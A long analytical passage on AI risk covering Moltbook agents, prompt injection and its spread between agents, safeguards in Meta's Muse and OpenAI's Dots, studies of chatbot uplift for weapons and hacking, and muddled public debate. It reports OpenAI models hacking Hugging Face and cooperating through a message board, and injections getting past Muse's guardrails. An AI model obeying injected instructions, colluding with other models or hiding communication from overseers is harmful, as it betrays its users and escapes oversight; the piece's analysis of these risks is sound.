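That last result is weaker than it sounds. Few of the classified accounts looked autonomous to begin with, and Li could classify the originators of only four themes. If someone picked four of the classified accounts at random, the chance of finding no autonomous one would be about 51 per cent:

0.847 × 0.847 × 0.847 × 0.847 ≈ 0.51

The method also leaves out 82 per cent of accounts because they posted fewer than five times. Li found no clear relation between the timing classes and signs of human involvement in the text, such as advertising language. This result doesn't support the method, but it doesn't refute it either, because an owner can schedule adverts at regular intervals.

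An agent can post irregularly without any human prompting. One that wakes every four hours and posts on one visit in five, at random, will have a coefficient of about 0.89, which puts it in the middle group. Another might post exactly every four hours, except for a single 44-hour gap when its owner switched off the computer. Over 20 gaps, including that one, its coefficient would be 1.45, and Li's method would label it human-influenced. Such interruptions must have been quite common, since OpenClaw runs on people's own computers.

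Mistakes in the other direction are also possible, because a person can use a simple script to post at fixed times. The accounts that looked autonomous made a median of 11.3 posts a day, but an agent that waits four hours between visits can visit at most six times a day. Some of these accounts were probably running on timers largely unrelated to Moltbook's normal schedule.

Li's main check used a shutdown in early February, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, which fits the idea that people were operating them. But Li writes elsewhere that the regular agents resumed first, without needing their owners. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but its stated start and end are about 68 hours apart. This check can't show much until someone resolves these contradictions.

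The percentages are therefore a rough guide at best. The database and the traced screenshots are stronger evidence that people staged much of the activity. Li's data is more useful for showing that the accounts interacted far less than a conspiracy would require. About 94 per cent of the comments Li collected replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other commented on one of its posts in return about once in 100 cases. Four accounts, probably controlled by one person, produced almost a third of the comments, nearly all on a single day.

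### Why an agent might write about a revolution

Some alarming posts probably did come from agents whose owners hadn't asked for them. Agents could write such posts without any hidden plan, because language models learn from human writing that includes Reddit threads and science fiction about rebellious robots. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Huamani that an agent asked to post on Moltbook will write something like a Reddit comment full of familiar ideas about AI. Other agents then read the post and continue the theme.

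The models also weren't learning from their time on the forum. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) contrasts them with two chatbots that Facebook trained in 2017 to negotiate over books, hats and balls. Those chatbots developed a strange shorthand because training rewarded successful deals but not proper English. The models on Moltbook had already finished training, so no reward could make them more likely to repeat a call for a secret language.

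An agent with access to a bank account could still empty it while imitating a villain. In *Moltbook*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander sets aside whether agents mean what they write and asks whether their posts have real causes and effects. The manifestos largely failed that test, since no agent is known to have acted on one.

The posts could have a delayed effect if AI companies collect them from the web and train new models on them. In an experiment reported in May 2026, Brach and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on Moltbook posts. They then tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. After the heaviest training, its score fell from 0.366 to 0.187.

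The damage seems to come from training on social media posts in general, not AI-written posts in particular. The researchers also trained a copy of the model on the same number of Reddit posts, and its score fell to 0.214. After the lightest training, the Reddit version did slightly worse, with 0.209 against 0.231. The two versions also declined by similar amounts in a separate test for harmful attitudes.

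The experiment used one model, one test of truthfulness and one sample of Reddit, so other models, tests or samples might produce different results. For now, there is no good evidence that Moltbook's posts are more harmful to future models than what people write on Reddit.

### The leak was real

While people worried about the manifestos, anyone who found the security hole in Moltbook's database could read 1.5 million API keys, the long passwords that programs use to identify themselves to each other. With these keys, an outsider could have posted as any agent on the site. The database also held about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained OpenAI keys that a thief could have used at the owners' expense.

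Wiz first contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and he had closed the last known opening by 01:00. The repair was quick, but another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently, and others may have found it without telling anyone.

Agents also published secrets. In more than two million public posts and comments, Brach and colleagues found 48 strings that looked like API keys, 140 that looked like passwords and seven that looked like the phrases that unlock a cryptocurrency wallet. Their software searched for patterns, so some of these will be false alarms and it will have missed other secrets. The count is small for that much text, but one real wallet phrase is enough to cost somebody their savings.

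OpenClaw itself attracted ordinary criminals. Nolan reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (2026) that within days, someone had uploaded 14 malicious add-ons to the site where users find new skills for their agents. The add-ons were disguised as cryptocurrency trading tools but infected the user's computer, and one reached the site's front page.

All this resembles the data theft and fraud that people already suffer without agents, and was much smaller in scale. Each OpenClaw user was in more danger than usual, though, because a single program had access to so much of that person's life.

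### Prompt injection

An agent that reads the web or someone's inbox will come across text written by strangers. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text there for the agent to follow as an instruction. OpenAI describes the danger as malicious instructions on other people's websites that mislead a model away from what its user intended.

A person can usually distinguish a boss's order from a burglar's letter, but a language model receives both as text. Training makes it better at telling them apart but doesn't make it fully reliable. In 2025 outside researchers told OpenAI about an attack on ChatGPT that had worked 50 per cent of the time in testing. The figure applies only to that attack, which OpenAI could then work on stopping.

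Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, thinks an agent is especially dangerous if it combines access to private data, contact with untrusted text, and a way to send information out, which he calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent without access to private data has no secrets to reveal, even if it reads strangers' posts. OpenClaw on Moltbook had all three. Willison named it his "current pick" for the product most likely to end in a disaster like the loss of the Challenger space shuttle, which happened after people ignored warnings.

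Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, found attempted prompt injections in 2.6 per cent of Moltbook's content. Nobody seems to have published how many agents followed the injected instructions.

#### When agents pass it on

The serious long-term worry is that an agent could follow a malicious instruction and pass it to others. Whether the instruction spreads or dies out depends on how many new agents each affected agent reaches, as with an infectious disease.

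Suppose, with invented numbers, that every affected agent posts a copy which 50 others read. If one reader in 100 obeys, each affected agent produces half a new one on average, and the outbreak soon fades. If four readers in 100 obey, each produces two. Starting from a single agent, the tenth round alone would affect 1,024:

50 × 0.04 = 2

2¹⁰ = 1,024

With a visit every four hours, ten rounds take 40 hours. A model that resists 99 per cent of attempts is far safer here than one that resists 96 per cent, although their test scores would look almost equally good. By the same calculation, more readers per post can turn a harmless weakness into an outbreak, even if the models don't change.

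In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi showed in a laboratory that a message could make an AI email assistant leak data and forward the message to other assistants. On Moltbook an attacker might not have needed agents to spread the message, because Wiz found that outsiders could edit any existing post. They could have put instructions straight into the posts that most agents read.

#### When they all fail at once

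Connected agents could also fail together without an attacker. Most of them run on models from a handful of companies, so a mistake in one model can affect many agents at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The computers had all received the same bad file, so the fault didn't have to spread from one to another.

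The evidence that AI systems can cooperate in ways their makers don't want comes from outside Moltbook. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face during a 2026 test of their hacking skills had used an internal message board to help each other with tasks, according to Fortune (2026). They were not consumer agents. Kahn adds that future agents may keep learning from experience, as Facebook's negotiating chatbots did. If such agents earned rewards for working together, they could well develop codes that people struggle to read, which would be much more worrying than a model repeating a line from science fiction.

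### From OpenClaw to Dots and Muse

Large companies soon moved into the same market. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026, and Meta bought Moltbook in March. By the end of September both companies were offering personal agents to people who would never have installed OpenClaw.

The craze may have sped up work on personal agents at OpenAI and Meta, but it didn't start it. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, in January 2025, a year before Moltbook. Meta's agent had also been long in development, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenClaw showed how much access people would give an agent if it was useful enough. Willison expected demand to grow for that reason, despite the danger.

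Meta announced its Muse agent on 8 September (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026). Muse can order groceries and telephone customer service for its user (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). He expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do (Bell, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, 2026).

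OpenAI's agents, called Dots, were at first available only on its Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to the much cheaper Plus plan worldwide, and they are on by default for businesses with ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). A Dot can watch someone's internet bill and look for a better deal when the price rises. It can also sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026). It will soon have its own email address (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026), which will be convenient but will also give strangers another way to send it text.

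Tens of millions of people may now have access to Dots, judging by how many pay for ChatGPT, but many of them will never switch one on.

Both products have safeguards that OpenClaw lacked in January. Muse runs on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud instead of on the user's laptop. According to Mathrubhumi (2026), it handles payments through substitute codes, so it never has access to the actual card number or password, and a second agent called Sentinel monitors what Muse sends and receives. Muse also needs the user's approval for sensitive actions. OpenAI likewise requires approval before a Dot buys anything through ChatGPT's Wallet, a payment feature for American users.

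These measures limit the damage from prompt injection but do not solve the problem. In tests before Muse's launch, such attacks sometimes got past its guardrails. An approval button works only if people read what they are approving, and someone who has approved 200 sensible grocery orders may not look closely at the next one.

### What 10 million agents could do

Connected agents could make many small thefts more like the single incident that California's definition of a catastrophic risk requires. If one malicious instruction reached 10 million agents and each sent the attacker $100, the total would be $1 billion. No known attack on personal agents has come close to that. Such an attack would have to work on nearly all of the agents and get past their approval checks, and banks would have to miss a sudden surge of identical payments.

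Malware has already done worse without any help from AI. In 2017 NotPetya, which the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Agents would give attackers another way to reach that scale. How much they add to the risk depends on whether it is easier to fool an agent than to break into the computer it runs on.

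Mass death would also require someone to connect agents to systems on which lives depend, such as hospitals, water supplies or power grids, and let them act there without effective checks. An agent that can only book flights and argue with an internet provider doesn't have that access. George Chalhoub of University College London made a similar point when he asked Nolan what would happen once agents managed companies' infrastructure or financial transactions instead of posting on a forum.

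The craze for OpenClaw is relevant to that mainly because of the habits it could create. People who let an agent run their inbox for a year without trouble may be more willing to let one run things at work, even though a good record with emails is weak evidence of how it would cope with an attacker at a power company. Employers could test fairly easily whether people carry their trust over in this way, by comparing how carefully staff with and without an agent at home check the same proposed action.

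## Consumer chatbots and help with weapons or cyberattacks

Someone who wants to attack other people can also ask a chatbot for help. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (July 2025) described ChatGPT agent, a new product that could plan a holiday. OpenAI thought it might also help a novice cause severe biological harm.

A chatbot's everyday skills and its ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks come from the same training. A company trains one general-purpose model on a huge range of text and sells it for almost every purpose, so the model that compares hotels has also learned from biology papers and software manuals. The most direct route from everyday technology to catastrophe is that someone asks such a model for help and uses its answer to kill people. This route doesn't depend on the app's revenue or its effects on society over decades.

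### Would a search engine have done?

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines uplift as a change in what people can do that results from access to AI. For weapons, the comparison has to include everything else an attacker could use. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, counts only what a model adds to search engines, published research and online forums. A chatbot's answer can therefore be correct and frightening but provide no uplift, if an attacker could get the same help from those sources.

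On 1 January 2025, a US soldier shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel as explosives in it went off. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the explosion. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. If so, ChatGPT may have done little more than save him time. But we can't know what he would have done without it, so single cases like this are a poor way to measure how much chatbots help attackers.

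### Why companies treat chatbots as dangerous

Anthropic ranks its safeguards in "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. Until May 2025 it released all its models under ASL-2, which included training them to refuse dangerous requests about weapons. It then released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), ASL-3 is meant to make models harder to use for catastrophic harm and harder to steal. A thief could run a stolen model without the safeguards in Anthropic's app.

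Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy requires stronger safeguards if it can't yet show that a model is far enough below the threshold for needing them. Anthropic applied these safeguards to Opus 4 on that basis, without having established that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later when it classed ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this and chose the classification as a precaution.

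This is a sensible way to decide on safeguards when a mistake could kill a great many people. It also means the "High" label doesn't measure uplift, so people who cite it as proof that ChatGPT can help make a bioweapon are claiming more than OpenAI did.

The precaution has since become routine. In August 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users a new default model, which its *GPT-5.6 August update* treats as High in both biology and cybersecurity. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treated the underlying model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic did not think the model had reached the next level, where its help could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

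### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest public test of whether chatbots help novices with real laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. The chatbots ran without their usual safety filters, so refusals by those filters can't explain a weak result.

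In one trial, participants worked without a teacher on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. Four people with chatbots completed the three core tasks, as did five without them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because so few people finished. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so chatbots might have cut people's chances by about three-quarters or more than doubled them. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group to succeed, but only 6.6 per cent did. They calculate that with so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

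The results for partial progress were slightly different. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the internet group got that far. In the chatbot group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished.

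The chatbots often suggested the wrong materials, which a novice is unlikely to notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, the people with chatbots found them less useful than they had in the second week, while the people without chatbots had become more convinced that they were missing out.

### Better answers on a screen

Chatbots helped much more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments a set of difficult questions and programming tasks related to biosecurity. They again compared working with chatbots to using the internet without AI. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between the two conditions, and 47 with technical backgrounds each worked in only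 one.

Zhang and colleagues report that chatbots made people 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure compares odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong), so it slightly overstates the gain. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. That is still a big improvement, although people with chatbots were wrong more than four times out of five.

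Novices with chatbots also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. On one virology test, the novices scored 28 per cent and the experts 22 per cent. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had what the researchers call ample time.

More surprisingly, the models often did better alone than with a novice in charge. Many of the written answers also seem to have contained model-written text, so the test partly measured how well people pass on a model's answers, which is a different skill from growing cells. In one long task, everyone received the key research paper at the start, and the chatbot group did no better than the other group. This suggests that some of the uplift came from finding the right source, though a fault in the instructions and some refusals by the models make that result less certain.

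In the analysis, 89.6 per cent of participants with chatbots gave no indication of difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The summary says they reported little difficulty, but some may have had difficulty and never mentioned it. Even so, few participants seem to have found the safeguards of mid-2025 much of an obstacle.

#### Grading plans

Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested one of the company's models before release. They asked 527 non-experts to write plans for imaginary attacks, some with the model and some with only a search engine. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. The researchers counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one.

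The researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They found the least uplift for biological weapons. After Amazon changed the model and its filters, the model no longer crossed the threshold in a repeat test.

The specialists also judged the model's instructions to be at expert level in 19 per cent of the biological plans, 68 per cent of the radiological ones and 69 per cent of the chemical ones. Yet the chemical plans didn't meet the standard for material uplift. Someone who looked only at the quality of the instructions would have concluded that the model was dangerous in all three areas.

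### From an exercise to an attack

Nobody carried out the plans in Amazon's study, so the grades are opinions about what might happen. The laboratory trial was more realistic, but Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials. They also split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. An attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention, make something dangerous, survive the process and then use it successfully.

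How much a chatbot matters depends on how many of these steps it helps with. Suppose an attack has five steps and a chatbot makes success at each one 1.4 times as likely:

1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 5.4

If a chatbot helps with only one step, the whole attack becomes 1.4 times as likely. Small uplifts across several steps can build up, but the trial found no sign that they did. The estimated effect on completing all three core tasks was 1.3, no larger than the estimate for a typical single task.

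In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. So although they took the danger seriously, they expected much of the uplift measured in the laboratory not to carry over to the outside world. The 2025 trial's best estimate was well below fivefold.

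The models in these trials are also out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial with late-2026 models, which is a serious gap when companies are giving free users models they class as High.

### A hundred thousand software flaws

Breaking into computers requires no laboratory, and AI can do much of the work itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the company's first model to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level above "High". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model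 widely, but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to selected users.

Attackers and defenders both begin by looking for software flaws. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4 per cent.

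That steady percentage is less reassuring than it sounds, because 1.4 per cent of a much larger number is also larger:

100,000 × 1.4% = 1,400

50,000 × 1.4% = 700

According to these figures, attackers exploited about twice as many flaws as the year before. But the flaws were in the software before anyone recorded them, and once a flaw is recorded, somebody can fix it. Without AI, attackers might have found some of them first.

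A software flaw is most dangerous after it has been found and before it is fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes VulnCheck's review of the flaws Anthropic had found with AI and listed publicly. Software maintainers had fixed 217 and had received reports of 4,866 more. Many maintainers are volunteers, and AI can generate reports much faster than they can deal with them.

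#### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

News of the flaws got out before the fixes were ready, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to work out how to exploit them before websites could update. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass attacks.

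AI helped the defenders find the flaws first, as its supporters would hope, but it also created an emergency for a large part of the web in a single week. If the attackers had been a little quicker, the same discovery could have been a disaster. None of this required a consumer chatbot, though people feared fast attacks partly because so many people now have access to capable models.

The evidence of misuse from 2025 is firmer. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November, it said that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used the same product to attack about 30 targets and got into a few. Claude Code is a tool for programmers, but anyone with an ordinary paid subscription could use it.

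These attacks involved theft and spying. A cyberattack that killed large numbers of people would have to disable something like a power grid or a hospital network, and keep it disabled while engineers tried to restore it. AI may well make it easier to break into such systems, but there is much less evidence that it helps attackers disable them or keep them disabled.

### How many people would try?

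The case for worrying about mass access starts with the number of users. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of a chatbot's billion users want to cause an epidemic, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding in any year without AI. Together they have about a 1 in 100 chance each year. If the chatbot makes success 1.4 times as likely, the chance rises to 1.4 in 100, which adds one epidemic every 250 years on average. If it makes success 5.4 times as likely, it adds one about every 23 years. Either increase would be alarming if such an epidemic killed millions.

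That calculation depends almost entirely on guesses about intent and skill. People who think intent and skill remain the real limits can point to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo nerve gas attack. Its attempts at biological attack failed even though it had money, laboratories and trained scientists. A lone novice with a chatbot would have far fewer resources. The counterargument is that the cult's scientists made mistakes a good adviser might have caught, and that a modern cult would have such an adviser in a chatbot.

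The focus on novices may therefore be misplaced. A trained biologist already has the practical skills that most people in the trial lacked, and can tell when a chatbot is wrong. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. There are far fewer trained biologists than novices, but a little help for one of them could matter more than a lot of help for thousands of people who can't keep cells alive.

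### If the app disappeared

Consumer access adds danger only if attackers couldn't get similar help elsewhere. The danger also depends on how well the app's safeguards work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and anyone can use it. Organisations doing legitimate research in these fields can apply for Mythos. The same model can therefore run both a holiday planner and a restricted research tool, with safeguards limiting what each customer can do with it.

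Strict safeguards also hinder ordinary users. If one biology question in a million comes from an attacker and a filter wrongly blocks one harmless question in 100, it will block about 10,000 harmless questions for each malicious one. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent to reduce such false alarms. It continued to block sensitive work in virology and toxicology. Most of the blocked requests may have been harmless, so the cut doesn't mean that the model became 85 per cent less safe.

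An attacker who can't get past these safeguards can download an open-weight model, whose maker publishes its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. The maker can't monitor how people use their copies, suspend their accounts or recall the model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, an American open-weight model released in November, refuses or redirects 88.9 per cent of harmful requests of all kinds. Roughly one in nine gets through, even before anyone alters the model.

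Beam has 501 billion parameters, so even when compressed it needs around 250 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. A criminal could rent a suitable server, but using one takes some technical skill, which may deter people who would only have typed a question into an app.

Open-weight models are also somewhat weaker. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best of them about three months behind the best public closed models in early December. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated a longer gap for hacking. If that gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with roughly GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability by spring 2027.

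Removing consumer chatbots would therefore delay most attackers by months and deprive the least skilled of an easy option. If the safeguards in the apps work well, removing them might hardly affect serious attackers, who would already get more help from an older model without safeguards than from the best chatbot. The delay would help defenders much more in cybersecurity than in biology, because six months is long enough to repair thousands of websites, but developing a new vaccine, testing it and making enough for everyone usually takes years.

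## How public discussion mixes everyday harm with catastrophe

Someone who warns that "AI is dangerous" might mean a misused selfie, a chatbot that flatters a suicidal teenager or a model that could help someone make a virus. These dangers have different causes and require different evidence. Conflating them means treating evidence about one as evidence about another, which can make people too frightened of an app or too relaxed about a catastrophe. This conflation takes at least four forms.

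### A privacy warning that ends with frontier AI

Kanchwala's article on the 1980s-style portraits went from Delhi Police's advice to calls to slow frontier AI. A reader could easily take one subject as evidence for the other, and that connection is hard to rebut because Kanchwala never claimed that a photo filter could help an AI system escape control.

Chatbot users do something similar with other harms. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes posts that list one consequence after another until AI seems to threaten the foundations of social order. Each consequence may be possible, but a long list can feel like an argument even without evidence that one item leads to the next.

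A headline can be dramatic without mixing everyday harm with catastrophe. In January 2020 the *New York Times* wrote in a headline that Clearview AI "might end privacy as we know it". The claim was strong, but both it and the article's evidence were about privacy.

### Strange behaviour as proof of a takeover

Elon Musk took Moltbook as a sign of the singularity, although people had staged much of the activity there. Facebook's negotiating chatbots caused a similar panic in 2017, when some newspapers reported that the company had shut them down because they had invented their own language. The researchers had actually made them stick to English, because they wanted chatbots that could negotiate with people.

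An odd incident is good evidence of a hidden plan only if it would be much less likely without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone sees a 1 per cent chance that the agents on a forum are plotting to escape. If they are plotting, there is a 90 per cent chance that one of them will post about a revolt. If they are only imitating science fiction, the chance is still 80 per cent. After seeing such a post, the person should put the chance of a plot at:

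(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.8) ≈ 0.011

That is 1.1 per cent, so the post has hardly changed anything. Counting frightening posts doesn't help much either, because it doesn't show what AI agents would do. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) used a language model to sort agents' fearful posts into categories such as "apocalyptic" and "existential anxiety", but these labels only describe what the agents wrote about.

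People may also credit a machine with decisions that its owner made. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites Johnson and Verdicchio's warning that people debating AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the humans behind them.

Some incidents deserve to be taken seriously. OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, and many accounts of losing control of AI include a step where models break into another company's systems. The incident wasn't a takeover, but it can't be dismissed as models imitating science fiction.

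### Only visible harm counts as "actual"

The opposite error is to dismiss catastrophic risk because the harm so far has been small. The closest published examples are from 2023, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes two of them. An editorial in *Nature* contrasted fearmongering about existential risk with "serious discussion about actual risks". A week later, *The Washington Post* called extinction from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Both publications treated visible harm as the test of whether a risk was real, though neither thought today's harms were trivial.

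We can't judge the risk of an AI catastrophe well from the harm visible today, because the conditions for such a catastrophe don't exist yet. Similarly, we can learn very little from a mild flu season about what an engineered virus would do.

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical that AI will cause human extinction, makes a more careful argument from experience. He argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technology, and that personal AI assistants will filter out manipulative messages much as spam filters do. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can permanently control superintelligent AI, replied in effect that humanity would get no second chance after an existential mistake. Both arguments appear in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used language models to break down what guests had said on Lex Fridman's podcast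 into separate premises.

Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agreed about the current state of the technology but disagreed about how quickly AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures. More evidence about today's scams or chatbots therefore can't settle their dispute unless it bears on one of those questions.

### One poll question for every danger

In September 2026, 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of Independents and 29 per cent of Republicans said that "AI risks" were very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). An illustrator who has lost her job and a biologist who fears an engineered epidemic could both give that answer. They might want different laws, and the percentages don't measure how many people share each concern.

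The answer options a survey offers also affect its results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked about AI in general. In one by the Pew Research Center, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer. Roser found that many people take a middle answer when they can, but that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. The comparison is good evidence about the general mood, but not about what people fear.

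Headlines can also confuse believing a disaster is possible with fearing it. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported on a Politico poll about whether AI could destroy humanity. Someone can think this possible without being terrified, just as people board planes knowing they could crash.

Asking about dangers separately better shows which ones worry people most. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said they were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. Anyone who saw only the 73 per cent figure might think extinction was the public's main fear.

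Experts also disagree about which risks are most worrying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked a panel of 272 experts to pick the three of 24 risks that worried them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8 per cent of the panel, followed by the centralisation of power, picked by 23.5 per cent. If everyone had picked at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent, so even the top choice was picked only about twice as often as expected by chance.

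### Joining the two without confusing them

Someone can argue that an everyday harm could contribute to a catastrophe without conflating the two, as long as they spell out the steps. "AI scams will destroy civilisation" includes no steps to check. "North Korean workers use chatbots to get jobs, and the state spends some of their wages on weapons" contains two claims that investigators can check, and readers can easily see that it doesn't explain how having weapons would lead to using them.

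Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen spell out the steps in their argument and accept that AI could also make humanity better at dealing with existential threats. Kasirzadeh also offers a reasoned link between everyday harm and catastrophe, arguing that many small harms could accumulate. Either argument could still be wrong, even if it is clear and honest.

People who connect everyday harm with catastrophe aren't necessarily confused. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports what AI experts named as the top misconception about catastrophic risk. One named the belief that it comes from rogue AI rather than from harms to society that accumulate slowly. Another thought the biggest danger was that people would rule out catastrophe as impossible.

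Loose vocabulary makes honest arguments harder to recognise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds loose vocabulary on both sides of the debate. Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on extinction, discusses lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly separating them. Yoshua Bengio, who warns of extinction, seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms.

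### How often does it happen?

Nobody seems to have measured how often public discussion conflates everyday harm with catastrophe. *Method, Mind, and Morality* notes that large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still fairly limited. Existing studies of news coverage mostly count topics or measure tone. For example, Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites an analysis that found British headlines about ChatGPT in early 2023 were often sensationalised. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared the risks that news outlets in different countries cover, but a count of risks doesn't show whether an article confuses them.

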